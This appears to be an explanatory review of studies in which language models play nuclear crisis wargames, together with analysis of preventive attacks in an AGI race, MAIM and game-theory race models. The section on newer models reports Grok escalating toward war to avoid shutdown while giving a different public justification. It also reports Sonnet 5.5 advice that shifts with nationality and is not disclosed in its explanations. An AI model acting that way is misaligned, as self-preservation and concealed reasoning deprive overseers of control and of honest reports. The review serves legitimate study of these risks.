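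In the opening move, all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but their restraint depended on their instructions. When the researchers added the president's priorities (protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two became less likely to hold fire. Asking the models to write out a team discussion before deciding also made them more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than them.

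Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the model's choices. An intelligence service using such a model might therefore get the same prediction for a cautious rival as for a reckless one.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear superpower. On every turn, it assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and the rival saw the action but not that it was accidental.

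The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same figure for nuclear threats. The table shows how often each model crossed a threshold and how many games it won against the other two.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
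|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser choice into the worst one.

No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent of the time when nuclear weapons had been used.

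GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but it became far more aggressive when there was one. In a game about the survival of its regime, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles that of a cornered power that believes it must act now or never. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, including the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

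In the scenario built around fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. Claude played the same scenario against Gemini and de-escalated, reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack.

Some of the models' reasons came straight from their instructions. Claude, playing a rising power, argued that it had to press its advantage because the opportunity might not come again, a warning taken from the scenario. Gemini called its unpredictability a strategic asset after its briefing had described its leader as unpredictable. Such passages show that a model can reason about acting before an opportunity passes, but they are weak evidence that it would decide on its own that an opportunity was passing.

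### A rival that cannot retaliate

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested what models advise a country with complete nuclear supremacy. Each model advised the country, Alpha, on the final move of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta and guarantee victory. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already sure to win, and ran each version 30 times. The table gives the launch rates of five of the nine models for English prompts.

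| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha sure to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The other four models, from Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched at least 79 per cent of the time in every version. The prompt encouraged this by saying that Alpha's leaders expected to win and by not mentioning civilians. Even so, launching gained Alpha almost nothing when it was sure to win anyway. GPT-5.2 launched every time, although it had been the most restrained model in Payne's games without deadlines, so a model's caution in one game is a poor guide to its advice in another.

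Language also mattered. When Alpha was sure to win, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to use English and 37 per cent when told to use Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English thus more than doubled the launch rate. In Japanese, Sonnet often brought up moral objections to killing millions, which the prompt never mentioned. Most of the models that nearly always launched in English did so in Japanese too.

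### How often do the answers change?

The largest test, by Jensen and colleagues, was a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

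The models rarely recommended nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so most often, recommended it in 1.9 per cent of responses. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

These results look very different from Payne's, partly because they are rates per answer, not per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the design of the games, the models or both must explain the rest of the difference.

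The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries have different doctrines. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

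All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that suggestion. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will see it.

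### Tests of newer models

By November 2026, newer versions had replaced several of these models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and models from the GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi families. In one scenario, an enemy battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and a preemptive strike to destroy it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side.

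Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 13 when they were French and in none when they were American. Its explanations contained arguments about proportionality and the laws of war but never mentioned nationality, so a commander could not tell from reading one what had changed the advice. The pattern did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company.

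In another scenario, an AI system handled a minor naval incident for a government, and all five models chose a diplomatic protest. Fitoussi then added to the scenario that parliament would shut the system down if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, much like a leader who gambles on war to stay in office, while the other models almost always still chose the protest. Grok's reasoning usually mentioned staying in command, but its public justification cited the dangers of removing AI oversight.

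One person ran this experiment for a blog, with few runs in some conditions, so it needs repeating. It still gives reason to doubt that the problem has gone away in newer models.

### Do the games create the escalation?

In some games, attacking is the best move. Fitoussi also ran a game in which Mistral annihilated a calm opponent, but the scoring favoured a strike whatever the other side did. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a strategy game whose aim was to destroy the enemy's base. Rushing to nuclear weapons was the dominant way to win, and Ricci attributes this largely to rules that made launches secret and simultaneous.

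In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the AI models set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But the models used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

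They ran each version only a few times. If models used nuclear weapons in half of such games, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no nuclear use in three games. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either this difference or the difference in goals could explain the contrast. If goals do cause escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a military would give its software goals too.

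Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy contain much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Other writing may encourage restraint. Touchent suspects that Japanese films, comics and memories of the atomic bombings explain the lower launch rates in Japanese, but could not inspect the training data. Either explanation would help developers look for a remedy, but would not make existing models' advice safer.

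Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Zhao doubts that models understand stakes as people do. But human players face no real stakes either, and they used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 CSIS-MIT games about Taiwan. Payne had no human teams play his scenarios, so nobody knows whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did. Presenting a decision as a game may also weaken a model's restraint. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

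Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings can make it escalate less. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small Mistral model that had little safety training. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they tested one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so the calmer advice may not have been better. The instruction also protects a government only if its staff remember to use it.

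### What a better test would look like

League and Dawson propose starting with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a list of options, which gives four combinations. Suppose they ran each combination 100 times, and the players used nuclear weapons in about 60 per cent of games with a goal and 10 per cent of games without one, whether or not they had a list. The goal would then be the main cause. If the rate changed with the list instead, the list could explain much of the escalation in earlier studies.

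A further study would test whether models reason about a crisis or just reproduce what happened in history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suggest starting from an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find where a model stops copying the record. They would then repeat both studies with other models to see whether the findings apply to language models in general.

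Running a simulation more times doesn't correct a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. They would therefore calibrate the models against outside standards such as mathematically optimal strategies, past crises and human players. But an optimal strategy depends on the values the designers assign to each outcome, and no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no historical record to compare with the most dangerous choices.

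Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officials would use, because the instructions, documents and tools in it may change how the model behaves. They also want to know whether a model's leanings alter what people decide. Researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of officers, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare how often each group struck first. If the advised teams struck more often, leaving the final decision to a human would not be a sufficient safeguard.

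## Would a state attack a rival to keep it from getting advanced AI first?

A government might attack a rival to stop it from building a more powerful AI system first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Some writers expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position.

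In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four things that believers in AGI expect it to provide: weapons that no other state can stop, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and propaganda strong enough to control a rival's politics. Fearon doubts that AGI could end nuclear deterrence, but a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

Suppose Estmark is a year away from AGI and Norland is three years away. Each could have a reason to launch a preventive attack. Norland may want to wreck Estmark's programme before Estmark becomes too strong to resist. Once Estmark has AGI, it may want to wreck Norland's programme to stop Norland from catching up and ending its monopoly.

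Let b be the chance, in Norland's estimate, that Estmark's lead will end in Norland's subjugation. Let s be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and e the chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war. If Norland thinks subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war, and ignores the cost of the operation, it should attack when

s × b > e

With s at 0.5 and b at 0.2, Norland would accept any risk of nuclear war below 10 per cent. If it puts b at 0.01 instead, it would accept only a risk below 0.5 per cent. Whether Norland attacks therefore depends as much on its leaders' beliefs about AGI as on its weapons' capabilities.

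### Ways to attack an AI programme

An attacker could aim at laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models or the people who build them. Mueller separates attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. The table applies both criteria to the main methods.

| Method | How extreme | How easy to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that corrupts data or code | Low, since the hardware survives | Hard, since it may look like an ordinary fault |
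| Cyberattack that cuts power or cooling | Medium | Possible, but investigators may need weeks |
| Physical sabotage | Low to high | Depends on the method |
| Assassination of researchers | High, even with few deaths | Depends on the method |
| Missile strikes on data centres | Very high | Almost immediate |

Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI sites anonymously. Attacks small enough to hide will usually do less damage. Suppose Norland thinks a secret cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping Estmark and a 30 per cent chance of being discovered, and that discovery would carry a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. With b at 0.2, s × b is 0.04, which is greater than e (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015), so Norland attacks. If missiles have a 60 per cent chance of stopping Estmark but a 40 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, s × b is 0.12, which is less than e (0.4), so Norland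 holds back.

Secret sabotage is also hard to deter. A state that expects to stay hidden has little fear of punishment, and good defences may not discourage it either if it can easily make many attempts. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give the attacker a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI programme in return may fail too, because a state that is losing the race could willingly sacrifice its own weaker programme to stop its rival's stronger one.

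Large attacks are easier to deter. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, so an attacker would have to consider American retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons. He adds that China may not want to attack. It could instead let American companies reach AGI first, steal their research and try to put it to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

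In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Data centres are therefore already military targets, but that war had begun for other reasons. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, wants American agencies to assess what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including preventive strikes on data centres. Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!* quotes his proposal from the South China Morning Post.

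### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for a standoff in which both superpowers had a secure second strike.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly disrupting training and escalate to attacking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would have to act whether or not the leading state could control its AI, because it could use a controlled superintelligence against them, and an uncontrolled one could threaten everybody. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid, because it would spend a fortune on a project that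 others would disable.

For this to work, states must be able to tell a rival's dangerous AI projects from its ordinary ones. Norland could find Estmark's data centres in satellite photographs and estimate how much electricity they use, but it would need spies or inspectors to learn whether the computers were serving customers or training a superintelligence. One warning sign would be AI that carries out AI research by itself, since each generation might then build the next too quickly for any rival to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and let rivals see more of what happens in data centres. They also favour building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

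In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders can point to cyberattacks and other limited sabotage, which would not need to reach every site. This answer is convincing if a project depends on one enormous data centre, but much weaker if the project can move its work elsewhere.

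Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Suppose each country reviews its rival's programme every month, with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 52 per cent for one country and 77 per cent for the two combined. Clearer rules and more open data centres could lower the error rate, but rivals would have to agree to them while they still distrusted each other.

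A state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then use it to block the attack. If so, the threat of sabotage would encourage states to hurry and to hide their work. Mazarr disagrees with MAIM most deeply about the lesson of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction let each superpower wait, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds. That puts both sides in a position closer to that of Wohlstetter's gunfighters.

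Hendrycks later answered critics in an article with Adam Khoja. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Hendrycks and Khoja argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If they are right, promises of good behaviour can't replace the ability to stop a rival. Patell and Guest object that this argument ignores ways a state could deliberately build trust.

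MAIM also depends on China fearing American superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, because American laboratories probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An article in War on the Rocks found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat that called for extreme measures. If China isn't afraid, it has no reason to sabotage American projects, so the threat meant to restrain the United States doesn't exist yet.

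### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most detailed study of the question is by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four variables determine the pressure to attack in their framework:

- how large and fast the expected shift in power is
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a peace in which the rival makes extreme demands.

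Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect its new weapons to limit retaliation. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast, when the rival's programme might fail or the laggard might still catch up.

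The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions but changes one phrase. The first version said that "preventive war" was relatively more likely to preserve a monopoly, while the later one says this of "preventive attacks", which can be much smaller than wars. Both versions call only war unlikely, so neither rules out a campaign of secret sabotage.

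Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the later version in the newsletter *Import AI 430* on when the danger is greatest. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the danger rises further if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but admits that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investors.

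*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, covers a wider set of dangers. According to RAND's summary, AI could give a state new opportunities for aggression, make its rivals want a preventive war, or reduce the casualties and material losses of fighting. It could also cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, take military action by accident, or give leaders bad advice. The article finds it unlikely that any of these would directly trigger a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight provides another safeguard. These are good reasons to expect restraint from leaders who think they can survive a rival's success, but weaker ones if leaders expect to lose their country whether or not they attack.

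Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more worried. In the same collection as Mueller, he argues that fierce competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He and Mueller disagree partly about timing. Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need years more to absorb it.

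Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a slow race could be worse because states would spend longer guessing about each other's progress. She argues that a faster and more open race could reduce misunderstandings. But competition may make states less open, and a fast shift in power leaves less time to negotiate. A faster race would help only if governments shared enough information to keep up with it.

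### Will leaders dismiss AGI as science fiction?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless.

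They don't find these reasons conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They suggest the early stages may already be visible, since AI now does much of the programming used to build new AI.

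The advances of 2026 make the first reason less convincing, because leaders can now see AI helping to build its successors. Rendall and colleagues also report that estimates of the time left until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect it within a decade. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

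Leaders can take AI seriously without expecting it to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that writes software well may still be unable to find every nuclear submarine. The Trump administration has also let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the AI race will decide who rules the world. Rendall and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, and that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence either. For now, peace depends more on what leaders think a rival could do with AI than on their ignoring it, and their views could change quickly.

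### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which ties the AI race to the most dangerous territorial dispute between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think the race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. China might see a chance to take the factories or cut off America's supply of chips, and the United States would have another reason to defend Taiwan. Each side might also rather see the factories destroyed than in the other's hands.

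Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way to stop an AI project that was close to success, because the leader could keep training models on the chips it already had. An attack would do more harm to a project that still needed years of new chips. China's reason to attack would therefore be strongest early on, when it was least certain that the project would succeed. But if Chinese leaders already wanted Taiwan for other reasons, even a modest fear of American AI might affect when they attacked.

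### Why the race models are pessimistic

Several researchers have used game theory to study the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In this game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

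Suppose Norland and Estmark each gain 10 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, the saboteur gains 12 and the victim 2. If both do, each gains 4. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and gain 4 instead of 10. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. Repeated play can't build trust if a state can't recover from its first loss.

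Root's results improve when he adds shared dangers such as the loss of control over AI. In the example, suppose each campaign of sabotage leads to secrecy and haste that reduce both countries' payoffs by 3. A lone saboteur would then get 9, less than the 10 it would get from cooperating. If the other side is already committing sabotage, a country would get −2 by responding in kind and −1 by holding back, so sabotage no longer benefits either country, whatever the other does.

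Tan's model of a shared danger gives the opposite result. The country that deploys AGI first takes nearly the whole prize, but the AI may be out of control and ruin everyone. The model has a "suicide region" in which rational states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 70 − 300 − 10, or −240, to Norland. If Norland waits and Estmark deploys, Norland faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, which is worth −300, so Norland does better to deploy first.

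The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this choice, because Norland's expected loss from it is the same either way. Deploying first is better by 60 whether the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 or 1,000,000. A larger catastrophe only means that countries deploy at an expected loss in more situations.

This result assumes that Estmark will deploy if Norland waits, that the danger is the same whoever deploys, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse it. If Estmark would take more care and cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent, waiting would be worth −200 to Norland, and it would wait. If the two countries could trust each other to wait, each would get 0. Norland would also wait if the winner had to give the loser 43 of the prize of 100, because the advantage of deploying first would then be less than its cost. Tan proposes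 sharing the prize in this way and making developers liable for the harm they risk.

In a study for RAND, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modeled an earlier stage of the race, before either side had committed itself. According to RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), each country could push ahead as fast as possible because it feared the consequences of slowing down. Tan reports that in their model, cooperation becomes stable when the harm from losing control of AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether a country can still influence its rival's decision.

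Tan's model is about deploying AGI, but it also suggests why a state might attack. If an attack could stop Estmark's project at an expected loss to Norland of 150, Norland would do better to attack than to deploy first or wait. These models show which beliefs would make an attack rational, but governments may not hold those beliefs, and none of the models estimates how likely an attack is.

### Reassurance instead of sabotage

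A leading state could reduce the danger of attack by convincing its rivals that it won't threaten their survival if it gets advanced AI first. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", and study how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained the power to do so. They identify two problems. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may not restrain it once it has overwhelming power. The type shift problem is that the government's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because power makes the existing ones more ambitious.

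Their first set of remedies is costly signals, whose costs reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. The table gives the four kinds, with a possible example of each.

| Kind of cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk, paid now | Funding a joint safety laboratory | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment, paid later whatever happens | Paying for inspections every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
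| Tying hands, paid only if the state breaks its word | Making a public promise | Damage to its reputation may be too small |
| Reducible, paid now and recovered through good behaviour | Placing assets in escrow | The assets may be worth too little |

Suppose an aggressive Estmark expects to gain 1,000 by dominating Norland later. It would willingly spend 100 on a joint laboratory to avoid being attacked before then, so Norland can't infer its intentions from the spending. A better signal would be for Estmark to place assets worth 300 in escrow with a third party, and forfeit them if it breaks its promise not to dominate Norland. But Estmark would still gain 700 by breaking the promise. The assets would have to be worth more than 1,000 to remove the temptation.

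The second set of remedies, foreclosure guarantees, would make domination difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build AI that lacks the ability to design decisive weapons or reliably refuses to do so. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee such refusals. Rivals would also need proof that no secret data centre was training a different system, and that the safe AI would not help build an unsafe successor. Even a harmless system could contribute to scientific discoveries with military uses.

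Patell and Guest accept that complete reassurance may be impossible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and use it. Real governments are less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will gain that advantage if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then try to destroy their state. Multiplied together, these estimates make b 0.1. If reassurance halves the last estimate, b drops to 0.05, and so does the highest risk of nuclear war that China would accept to prevent such an attempt. Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy and instructions that tell AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty.

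*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that depends less on trust. Whoever reached AGI first, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Protecting the industry lowers s for a rival considering sabotage. The defences lower b for the United States, which would have less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough. Mazarr recommends similar preparations, along with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes.

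These protections can also make it harder to reassure a rival. If Estmark spreads its work across ten hidden sites, Norland has less chance of stopping it by sabotage, but is also less able to check what Estmark is doing. Mueller notes that a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. Protection also costs money and slows companies down, so they may resist it.

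Governments could share safety research without making this trade-off. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing these methods would reduce the fear of an accident, but a rival might still worry about what a state would do with an AI it fully controlled.
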